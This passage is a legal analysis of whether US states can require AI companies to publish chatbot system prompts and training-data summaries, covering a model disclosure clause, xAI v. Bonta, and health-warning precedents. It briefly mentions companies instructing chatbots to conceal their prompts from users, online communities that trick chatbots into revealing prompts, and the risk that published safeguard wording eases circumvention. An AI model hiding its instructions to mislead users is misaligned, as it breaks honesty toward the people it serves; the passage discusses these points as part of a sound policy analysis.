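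Patents involve a similar bargain. An inventor must publish how an invention works to get a patent, but can forgo the patent and keep the invention secret. Because a company could likewise refuse the immunity, a court has less reason to treat the disclosure as forced. The government still can't attach just any condition to a benefit, but this one is closely connected to the immunity. The bill would leave professionals responsible for their advice, and a doctor can hardly judge a tool without knowing its instructions. In practice, though, a company whose chatbot mostly serves ordinary consumers would gain little from the immunity and could ignore the offer.

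The federal government can also ask for prompts as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on carrying out the order, requires agencies to request some basic documents from every vendor, including an acceptable use policy. If an agency decides it needs more, it may ask for "system-level prompts", especially those on how a model responds when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They should make the transparency requirements material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

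The memorandum is due to expire in December 2027. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has made it mandatory procurement policy department-wide. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Requesting the actual prompt would partly answer that criticism, since the agency could read the instructions instead of relying on the vendor's evaluation of them.

A government agency buying a chatbot can ask for its system prompt as a condition of the contract, and a vendor that objects can sell to someone else. This would give the prompt to the agency but wouldn't make it public. The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government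 is paying for, which are permitted, from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. A request for the prompt of the chatbot being bought is the permitted kind. A refusal to deal with any company that didn't also publish the prompts of its consumer products would be much more doubtful.

A mandate gives the company no such choice, short of leaving the market. It therefore has to pass the full First Amendment test.

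### A model clause

A state that wanted to require publication could enact something like this:

> (a) A company that offers a chatbot with more than one million monthly users shall publish on its website, word for word, the chatbot's standing instructions. (b) "Standing instructions" means text that the company writes or selects, that the chatbot receives across users or sessions, and that users cannot see. The term includes descriptions of tools and any text that the company's software adds to a user's message. It does not include information about a particular user or material that the chatbot retrieves to answer a particular question. (c) The company shall publish every version within seven days of first using it, give the dates of use, and keep old versions available. (d) The company may black out a passage if publication would reveal a trade secret or endanger security or public safety.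 It shall mark the place, state the ground, and keep a complete copy for five years. (e) This section does not require the company to explain, evaluate or defend an instruction.

The phrase "across users or sessions" comes from the RISE Act, and the five-year copy comes from Ball's draft. The duty applies to the company that offers the chatbot because that company decides what goes into the input. For example, when a developer publicly releases a model's weights, whoever hosts the model can choose the prompt.

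A requirement to publish system prompts would compel speech, so the state would have to justify it. The state's best option is to seek review under *Zauderer*, the lenient test for required disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech.

The hardest question may be whether a system prompt is commercial speech. Under the narrow definition, commercial speech only proposes a transaction, and a system prompt doesn't fit because the company writes it for a machine and never shows it to customers. The state would have to rely on the wider definition and argue that the prompt is a working part of the product on offer. That argument has some support. The New York trial court that upheld the social media law in August 2026 treated a platform's current policies as part of its terms, and the Ninth Circuit remarked in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that existing policies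 may be commercial speech. A prompt resembles a policy because it sets out what the service will and won't do. But users agree to a platform's terms, whereas they haven't seen the prompt and so can't agree to it. The state's argument could also fail if the Supreme Court takes the Oregon drug-price case and narrows the definition.

The clause does better on the "purely factual" requirement, since an inspector can check the published text against the one in use. Some prompts contain opinions, and the alleged Grok instruction contained a very contentious one. But while a company that publishes its own estimate of catastrophic risk repeats a claim about the world, publishing "answer in a friendly tone" claims only that its chatbot runs on those words, and paragraph (e) ensures that the disclosure claims nothing more.

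The disclosure can be called "uncontroversial" because nobody would dispute that the published text is accurate, and the text concerns the company's own service, unlike the abortion notice in *NIFLA*. A court that looked only at the topic might still hesitate over instructions about race or elections, so the clause covers all standing instructions, most of which are routine. A law that covered only prompts about politics would look as though the state had singled out a controversial topic, and one passed openly to expose left-wing or right-wing companies would be worse.

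The last step is to ask whether the burden is justified. In *NIFLA* California's concern was hypothetical, but here a state could point to Grok and Gemini. It could also cite a survey by Neumann and colleagues, in which respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, though the survey had only 109 respondents and they gave up nothing by saying they wanted it. The state has an argument even if *Zauderer* covers only the prevention of deception, because some companies instruct their models to conceal the prompt, and a user who takes a slanted answer for the model's ordinary output has arguably been misled. A company could reply that a general notice about hidden instructions would prevent this, but users still wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

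The clause would probably survive if a court accepted that the speech was commercial. If the court then found the disclosure too controversial for *Zauderer*, the state could still try to meet intermediate scrutiny. The company would respond that a confidential report to a regulator would be enough. If the speech was not commercial, the clause would face strict scrutiny and probably fail.

### Is a prompt protected editorial expression?

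Developers would probably rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain individual decisions to users. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. A developer can argue that writing a system prompt is also expression, because the prompt shapes what the chatbot will discuss and in what tone.

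The state replies that the Florida and Texas restrictions interfered with the content of the feed, while the clause doesn't change any answers. xAI could keep any instruction it liked as long as it published it. *Moody* itself treated content restrictions and disclosure duties differently. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to explain decisions unduly burdened the platforms' expression, citing *Zauderer*. Publishing a system prompt seems less burdensome than explaining huge numbers of individual decisions.

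An older case, *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), gives developers more help. The Supreme Court let a libel plaintiff question journalists about their editorial decisions, but added that a law would be unconstitutional if it opened the editorial process to examination merely to satisfy curiosity or serve some general public interest. A state could not make a newspaper publish its editor's memos to reporters, and a system prompt looks a little like such a memo. A company that has to publish its prompt may also soften its instructions for fear of losing customers, and supporters of disclosure openly hope that customers will leave companies with slanted prompts. A judge could see this as the state using publicity to change instructions that it couldn't order the company to change.

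The strength of the comparison depends on whether a chatbot's answers are the company's own expression, which *Moody* didn't decide. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the majority, wondered whether the analysis would change if a platform left its decisions to an AI tool. That doubt helps the state less here, because people usually write the system prompt, even if a machine writes the answers.

Still, most of what a general chatbot does is unlike a newspaper's work. It fixes spreadsheets, translates letters and explains tax forms, and its prompt is mostly about how to do such jobs. Courts would probably treat its maker more like the seller of a product than like an editor. The clause would be much harder to defend if applied to a chatbot that a church or a political magazine built to present its own views. The threshold of a million users would exclude most such groups, and a careful legislature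 would also exempt news organizations.

### What about secrecy and security?

Companies keep prompts confidential partly to protect methods that took work to develop. Trade-secret law could support a separate claim against the state, which paragraph (d) is meant to prevent. The trade-secret objection has also become somewhat weaker in practice. Anthropic and xAI publish their prompts while competing with other developers, and xAI even lets others reuse its text under an open license. Neumann and colleagues describe active online communities that trick chatbots into revealing their prompts and collect the results. Those collections are a poor substitute for a legal duty to publish, since a chatbot pressed for its prompt can make one up, but they make it harder to argue that publication would destroy a well-kept secret.

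Security is a better reason for withholding some passages. Someone who knows the exact wording of a prompt's safeguards may find it easier to get around them. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a document listing especially dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model will avoid them. Publishing the list would spread those techniques. The group would let a company black out such a passage and explain why, perhaps after outside experts had confirmed that it contained nothing else.

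The existing proposals differ on what a company could redact. The RISE Act allows redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, so a developer would have to reveal the bomb list or give up its immunity. Beyer's bill allows redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, but has no general exception for trade secrets. Ball's proposal allows both kinds of redaction, and paragraph (d) does the same.

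A company could black out the instructions the public most needs to see. For example, it might claim that an instruction never to criticize the chatbot's owner is a trade secret. A regulator that suspected this could demand the complete copy. A company could also publish a false prompt, but its files and employees could expose the lie. The AI Futures Project compares this with lying about the calories in a cookie, and suggests pairing the duty to publish with protection for whistleblowers. That seems right, but an employee who secretly changes the prompt won't also update the public copy. The company would only catch the change if it generated the public copy automatically from the text in use.

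### What if the prompt keeps changing?

A system prompt can differ from one conversation to the next. Turning on web search adds a paragraph about searching, and turning on memory adds another paragraph along with personal details from the user's earlier chats. A company could therefore have several million versions of its prompt, and it might reasonably ask which ones it has to publish.

A developer could publish the template for its system prompt. The Grok prompt that xAI released in May 2025 worked this way, and its markers showed which lines the software includes only when search or memory is on. A reader can see every standing instruction and the condition that triggers it, without seeing anything about a particular user. If a developer tests two versions of a prompt on different groups of users, it would publish both.

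The clause rightly excludes personal details and web pages, because publishing what a chatbot has stored about someone would violate that person's privacy, and a company can't list in advance every page its product might read. A separate rule could let users see the text stored about them. The clause also misses instructions that a model writes for itself. Neumann and colleagues describe proposals for models that review their own performance and add to their own prompts. If such models became common, the definition would have to cover text that the company lets the chatbot keep and reuse across users, as well as text that the company writes or selects.

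The RISE Act gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version. xAI reversed the May 2025 change quickly, so a rule that required only an up-to-date copy every 30 days might never have revealed it. Paragraph (c) would have required xAI to publish the text even after withdrawing it, with the dates on which Grok had used it.

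## What happened when a training-data disclosure law went to court?

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, is named after the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would pause the law during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused on March 4, 2026. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18. The court had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains in force.

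### What AB 2013 requires

A developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train its system, covering at least twelve topics. Most of these topics are matters of record, including the sources or owners of the data, the types of data, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), the period of collection, the dates of first use, and any purchases or licenses. Several need little more than a yes or no, such as whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training rather than collected from the real world.

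Two topics go further because they concern purposes: how the datasets serve the system's aims, and what the developer meant to achieve by cleaning or modifying them. A developer that removed duplicates could easily explain why, but one that removed text it considered hateful would be closer to stating an opinion.

The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and has no exception for small companies. It exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defense. It doesn't set its own penalties. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, but by January 2026 the attorney general had not done so or explained how detailed the required training-data summaries must be.

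The first summaries were very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partnerships, and gives "around 2018" as the start of collection. An illustrator might learn from it which sources and years to check, but not whether a model had trained on a particular drawing. xAI also posted a summary, which *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes as a precaution that gave away no trade secrets. The company says it worries that California will decide the summary isn't enough.

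### xAI's objections

xAI made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes trade secrets without payment, and that it is too vague to follow.

On speech, xAI argued for strict scrutiny because the law dictates the content of what a developer must publish. It also accused the state of favoring some viewpoints over others. It pointed first to the law's exemptions, which in its view let developers of aviation or military models keep their data private because the state approves of their purposes. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, and aircraft systems don't seem to express viewpoints. xAI also cited a legislative analysis of the bill that mentioned identifying and reducing bias. It inferred that California wanted to change what Grok says by pressuring xAI over its training data.

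xAI's more practical argument was that the summaries wouldn't help customers. People who choose a chatbot care about how well it works, and they can learn that from tests, including those xAI publishes on political bias. Few customers could judge a model from the size and sources of its datasets. A rival developer could, and would know what to collect next.

### Why the judge called the summaries commercial speech

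The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the judge's reasoning on speech at length. The judge began with Ninth Circuit decisions that treated required disclosures as commercial speech even though they didn't propose a transaction. It was enough that the disclosures informed the parties to "actual or potential" transactions about those transactions. He found that AB 2013 did this because the summaries help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output rather than choose another one.

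On the argument about bias, he noted that the phrase xAI had quoted about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He saw nothing in the statute that suggested a plan to censor models or influence their answers. As an example of a nonpolitical use, he described a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. Some customers might avoid a model because they thought its data had a political slant, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

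This part of the ruling seems persuasive, though limited. A customer can have an ordinary commercial reason to care about bias, since a model trained mostly on American medical records may give worse answers about patients elsewhere. It would be different if AB 2013 told developers which biases to look for and made them report what they found, but it doesn't.

### Why he didn't use the most lenient test

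Treating the summaries as commercial speech left Judge Bernal with two possible tests, *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries purely factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is most of what *Zauderer* requires. But he chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He cited *Milavetz*, a case on debt relief agencies, in which the Court noted that it had applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate scrutiny test, to advertisements that weren't likely to mislead. He considered AB 2013 "even further afield" because it isn't about advertisements.

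This is the weakest step in the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge, had already held in its 2019 case on cell phone radiation that *Zauderer* applies to laws that aim to do something other than prevent deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the law, makes this point in a brief to the appeals court. The judge may have had in mind the Oregon drug-price case, where the Ninth Circuit had used intermediate scrutiny just over six months earlier, but that doesn't explain why disclosures he was inclined to call factual and noncontroversial should face the stricter test.

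### "A distinct possibility"

When the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, he responded to the claim that the summaries were worthless to customers by writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them.

He still thought xAI might win later. Evidence could show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the state could have achieved its goal by requiring less. He added that consumer curiosity generally doesn't justify compelling speech, though California might prove it had better reasons. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not the probable success that a preliminary injunction requires.

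The judge found only that xAI hadn't yet shown a likely First Amendment violation. He didn't predict which side would win, saying he didn't have enough information. The Volokh Conspiracy's headline that the law "likely" complies with the First Amendment overstates the ruling.

xAI could argue that the lack of information should have counted against California, because the state has to justify its law under intermediate scrutiny. The judge instead relied on the rule that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed. The lack of information would have mattered less under *Zauderer*, because little evidence is needed to see a reasonable link between the summaries and informing customers.

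### Is a "high-level summary" too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complained that it couldn't know whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and the twelve topics are only a minimum. In an example from the complaint, reported in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list the Library of Congress.

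Judge Bernal thought this claim would probably fail as well. Even if "high-level summary" is unclear by itself, the statute follows it with a precise list of topics, and the Ninth Circuit had accepted laws with no list of factors. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger category. The judge left that question for later, wanting more evidence about how the industry uses these words and what the legislature meant.

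The example of "the Internet" seems fair, though, and the judge's answer doesn't resolve it, because a list of topics doesn't specify how much a developer should write about each one. The attorney general could settle most of this by publishing guidance or a sample summary.

### Trade secrets are a separate limit

Even if California wins on speech, it must also defeat a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. Trade secrets can be property. Information generally qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep it secret. xAI gives the example of legal data. Any developer would think of the courts' own websites, but one that found less obvious sources would have an advantage until its rivals learned about them.

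The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies had to register pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling them, and submit research on their safety. In 1978 Congress changed the rules so that the agency could publish much of this research and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's research could be property, and that whether disclosing it was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing studies submitted in that period could be a taking. Disclosing later studies was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. The Court didn't block the law even for the earlier studies, because Monsanto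 could sue the federal government for compensation.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is closer to AB 2013. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. Although an ingredient list is about as factual as a disclosure can be, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down as a taking without compensation. The lead opinion called the possible economic loss "potentially tremendous" because the lists would make it much easier to copy a brand. It also said, in a passage that xAI quotes, that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets. The companies got nothing comparable to a pesticide registration in return for the lists, since they were already selling a legal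 product.

A law can therefore be unconstitutional even if it requires only facts. Requiring more precise, checkable facts makes a disclosure easier to defend as factual speech, but it can also make the disclosure more useful to competitors and so strengthen the developer's property claim. If California demanded the exact proportion of each source in Grok's training data, the answer would be a fact rather than an opinion, but xAI's property claim would be much stronger than it is now.

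The comparison with food labels has the same problem. Supporters of AB 2013 call the summary an ingredient label, which helps their argument on speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when it argued about trade secrets at the hearing, and says that xAI can't use the comparison there and reject it on speech. But the comparison hurts the law's supporters on trade secrets, because *Reilly* was about ingredients and the state lost. California's better answer is that the Massachusetts law required a list of each brand's contents in order, while AB 2013 requires only a general summary, which can use ranges.

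xAI has two theories of how the law takes its property. The bolder one is that publication is automatically a taking, because a trade secret consists of the right to exclude others and publication ends that right. The other uses the balancing test that the lead opinion applied in *Reilly*, which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

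Dates matter under the second theory. xAI says it started developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. The company released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the governor signed the bill. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew the duty would take effect. If courts follow *Monsanto*, xAI has a better claim for its older models than for its newer ones. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's retroactive reach could strengthen the claim.

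xAI's argument has a good reply even for the older models. Monsanto's expectation came from a statute that specifically promised confidentiality. xAI relies on general trade-secret laws, which mainly protect a company against theft and misuse by others and don't promise that a legislature will never require disclosure. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of studies submitted before 1972, when there was no specific promise, even though a general federal law already penalized officials who leaked trade secrets. xAI could answer that Monsanto gave the government those studies, whereas xAI has kept its information to itself.

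Judge Bernal didn't need to resolve any of this, because xAI hadn't shown specifically how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". It is difficult for a company to describe a secret well enough to prove that it has one, but courts can help by, for example, letting it file evidence under seal.

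The trade-secret claim is also in tension with xAI's other arguments. If a summary as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, xAI would lose very little by complying. If the law clearly requires much more, the trade-secret claim is stronger but the vagueness claim is weaker. xAI can reasonably say that it doesn't know which is true, but that uncertainty makes it hard for a judge to find that the law will probably destroy its secrets. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing, and that xAI would probably have to show why its position was different.

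A legislature can avoid most of this trouble by letting developers withhold trade secrets. SB 53 allows them to redact trade secrets from what they publish, but AB 2013 has no such exception.

### The appeal

In May 2026, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It again asked for strict scrutiny. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which opposes xAI's position, xAI argues that the summaries don't propose a transaction and that it has no economic motive to publish them. xAI also argues that Oregon's drug companies report to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. Finally, it argues that even if the summaries are commercial speech, *Zauderer* should cover only misleading advertising.

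The argument about motive would apply to most disclosure laws, because legislatures usually require a disclosure when the seller wouldn't make it voluntarily. Tobacco retailers, for example, have no economic reason to mention disease. The difference between reporting to an agency and disclosing to the public matters more, but Oregon's agency generally posts the reports it receives, so the contrast with AB 2013 is smaller than it looks.

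California responded in July, calling the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state argues that the information helps people compare models and work out where the models' limitations and biases might come from. It also argues that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish. According to Popular AI, xAI replied that even an incomplete list of its sources could show competitors which data to gather.

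Two of the briefs supporting California urge the court to be more lenient than Judge Bernal was. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants the court to apply *Zauderer* and uphold the law. It stresses that xAI writes its own summary and can add any context it likes, so the state isn't dictating what xAI says. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's similar view that laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate should get relaxed review, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The institute's support is notable because its purpose is to defend free speech, which it sees as including the public's access to information.

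*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), also supports the law on safety grounds. It suggests that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses something about its data. AB 2013 would help only a little with this. A developer has to say whether it cleaned its data and why, but a high-level answer wouldn't show how thoroughly it did so.

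*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the three judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case at the November argument. They cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate reporting. The climate decision, issued nine days before the argument, had upheld some duties and blocked others. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. California could answer that a required disclosure must relate to the product offered, as a summary of training data does. That limit comes from the D.C. Circuit's meat-labeling case.

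Skeptical questions don't always predict the result, and California could win in several ways. The court could agree that the summaries are commercial speech and leave intermediate scrutiny in place. xAI could then return to the trial court, where the case is on hold, and try to prove that the summaries are of little use. If the court applied *Zauderer* instead, xAI would have much weaker grounds for its challenge. The court could also rule only that xAI's evidence was too weak and leave the choice of test for later.

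If xAI won, the effect on other laws would depend heavily on the court's reason. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on speech could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. California could amend the statute to fix a vague phrase or add an exception for trade secrets, but an amendment wouldn't undo a ruling that strict scrutiny applies to a required factual summary of a product's training data.

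## How have courts treated warnings about disputed health risks?

AB 2013 leaves the wording to the developer, but with most health warnings, the government writes the text and the seller has to display it, even if the seller thinks it's wrong. A state that required a chatbot to display a danger notice written by the state would have to defend it under the cases on health warnings. Many of those cases come from the Ninth Circuit, which is also hearing xAI's appeal.

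### Cell phones in Berkeley

In 2015 Berkeley, California, required phone retailers to notify every customer that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra may expose them to more than the guidelines allow, and that the manual explains how to use the phone safely. An earlier version of the notice added that the potential risk was greater for children. A trial judge blocked that sentence because it conflicted with federal law, and the city passed the ordinance again without it.

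In *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit accepted that nobody had proved that phones harm people, but called this "beside the point". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had also known this in 1996, when it chose a wide margin of safety and set exposure limits about 50 times below the level that harmed laboratory animals by heating their tissue. Its tests assumed that people carried phones in a holster or belt clip, 10 to 15 millimeters from the body, and it required manufacturers to explain the necessary distance in their manuals. Most people in a survey didn't know about this, and Berkeley wanted shops to tell them.

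CTIA, the phone industry's trade association, objected that the notice was inflammatory. The court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and upheld the notice by two votes to one. The majority reviewed the notice sentence by sentence and found each one true. It acknowledged that "a statement may be literally true but nonetheless misleading", but thought the opening reassured buyers by telling them that their phones met federal guidelines. "RF radiation", the phrase CTIA disliked most, was the FCC's own term. Retailers could also add their own text to the notice. CTIA had no evidence that any retailer had wanted to, that buyers had misunderstood the notice or that sales had fallen.

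Judge Friedland dissented. The notice begins and ends by mentioning safety, so Friedland thought a buyer would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket is dangerous, and that Berkeley had offered no evidence of this. The FCC had written that exposure well above its limit shouldn't be unsafe. The dissent's reading seems more natural, because cities don't usually issue notices to reassure people about risks they weren't worried about.

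Seven years earlier, the same court had blocked San Francisco from requiring a fact sheet about phones. The facts in it were accurate, but it also recommended ways to reduce exposure. The Ninth Circuit (2012) thought consumers might take this advice as the city's opinion that phones are dangerous. Berkeley avoided this problem by referring buyers to the manufacturer's manual instead of giving its own advice.

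In 2020, after the FCC had objected to Berkeley's ordinance, a trial judge held that it conflicted with federal policy. That ruling didn't concern free speech, so the 2019 decision in Berkeley's favor still matters for other disclosure laws.

### Proposition 65 and glyphosate

California voters adopted Proposition 65 in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer or reproductive toxicity", and a business with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to one. The standard for listing a chemical is weaker than the word "known" suggests. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained that the state must list a chemical if any of five designated bodies has formally identified it as a cause of cancer, and that evidence from animals alone can be enough. One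 of the five is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

IARC assesses hazards, or whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. A risk is the chance that the substance will cause cancer at the doses people actually receive. Proposition 65 partly accounts for the difference by exempting a seller from the warning if it can prove that lifetime exposure would give cancer to no more than one person in 100,000. But a private citizen who sues over a missing warning only has to allege plausibly that the product contains the chemical, and can keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. A cautious seller may therefore print the warning even if its product is safe.

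Glyphosate is the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) listed it in 2017 because IARC had classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded that it was not likely to be. The standard warning, that California "knows" glyphosate to cause cancer, would have been very hard to defend, so the state tried to write a balanced one. OEHHA's 2021 draft said that other authorities, including the EPA, had found either that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer or that the evidence was inconclusive. The final text, in OEHHA's *Warnings for Exposures to Glyphosate from Consumer Products*, gave the EPA's conclusion more plainly. The table shows the final text beside Berkeley's notice.

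| Part of the text | Berkeley, cell phones (upheld) | California, glyphosate (blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "The City of Berkeley requires that you be provided the following notice" | "CALIFORNIA PROPOSITION 65 WARNING" |
| Background | The federal government requires phones to meet exposure guidelines "to assure safety" | "Using this product can expose you to glyphosate" |
| Central statement | With a connected phone in a pocket or bra, "you may exceed the federal guidelines" | IARC "classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans" |
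| Other side | None | The EPA "has determined that glyphosate is not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and other authorities agree; risk varies with exposure |
| Where to read more | The phone or its manual, on "how to use your phone safely" | A state web page, including "ways to reduce your exposure" |

California had a good argument that its warning was factual. In its brief, *Natl Assn of Wheat Growers v. Zeise Opening brief* (2021), the state defended an earlier proposed wording as factual, uncontroversial and not misleading. Courthouse News reported that at the oral argument in 2023, the state's lawyer pointed out that even the EPA, which disagreed with IARC about the science, considered the warning neither false nor misleading.

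The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled 2–1 against the state in November 2023, in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*. This time the court asked what impression the whole warning would leave, as Friedland had urged in the Berkeley case. It found that the warning's overall message, that glyphosate is unsafe, was "at best, disputed". Even with the sentence about the EPA, the warning favored one side of an unresolved scientific debate, so *Zauderer* didn't apply.

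The warning also failed intermediate scrutiny. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the court's objection to making sellers warn of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body". The court thought that such a warning didn't directly advance the state's interest in public health, and that California could publicize IARC's finding itself, on its own website or through paid advertisements.

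The glyphosate warning looks fairer than the phone notice in one respect, because it gives the opposing view, while Berkeley left out the FCC's wide safety margin. But it helped Berkeley that its central statement concerned a federal rule. People who disagreed about whether phones are dangerous could still agree on what the rule was and when a phone might exceed its limit. California's central statement also accurately reported IARC's decision, but the only reason to put it on a bottle of weedkiller was to suggest that IARC might be right.

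The change in how the court reads a warning may have mattered just as much. If the 2023 panel had considered Berkeley's notice, it might well have agreed with the dissent. The judge in the 2025 acrylamide case tried to reconcile the two decisions by noting that Berkeley had not linked phones to cancer or any other specific effect. That difference is real, but a notice can still worry people without naming the danger.

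### Three wordings for acrylamide

Acrylamide forms in potatoes, grain products and coffee when people fry, roast or bake them. California listed it in 1990 as an industrial chemical, and researchers only discovered it in food in 2002. The state considered an exemption for chemicals that cooking produces, partly because warnings might put people off foods they need for a balanced diet, but never adopted one. In 2019 the California Chamber of Commerce sued on behalf of food businesses. The state rewrote its suggested warning twice during the lawsuit:

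- The original version described acrylamide as "known to the State of California to cause cancer".
- In a version that took effect in 2023, it was "a probable human carcinogen", and the text added that a person's risk depends on many factors, including how much they consume.
- The version from January 2025 attributed the finding to a named body. A seller could choose IARC ("probably carcinogenic to humans"), the EPA ("likely to be carcinogenic to humans") or the federal National Toxicology Program ("reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans").

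The state had more scientific support for warning about acrylamide than about glyphosate, since all three bodies regarded acrylamide as a cancer hazard. Rats and mice that consumed it developed tumors. But an epidemiologist for the Chamber reviewed 62 studies of people's diets and found none showing that acrylamide in food raised the risk of cancer. The National Cancer Institute found no consistent evidence of a link and noted that humans and rodents process the chemical differently. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the risk to humans was unclear and that the doses in animal studies were far higher than those in food.

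California's experts replied that the human studies were bound to be weak because a study would have to follow people for at least 30 years, and people's diets vary too much to measure exposure well. One expert also cited recent studies that did find associations with some cancers, including ovarian and breast cancer.

The trial court blocked the original warning in March 2021. The state accepted the order, but a private group that supported the warning appealed. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the order because of what it called "robust disagreement" among reputable scientific sources. In its final judgment on May 2, 2025, the trial court permanently barred the state from requiring any of the three versions of the warning.

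According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the state had effectively conceded that the first two versions of the warning were unconstitutional. It defended the third by arguing that each sentence was true and that the warning repeated the agencies' conclusions word for word. The judge agreed that the individual sentences were true but found that shoppers would still take the warning to mean that eating the food raised their own risk of cancer, which scientists hadn't settled. The state had also justified the law by the importance of warning people about cancer. The judge wrote that it couldn't "have it both ways" by presenting a warning meant to persuade shoppers that they face a risk as a neutral report of what agencies have concluded.

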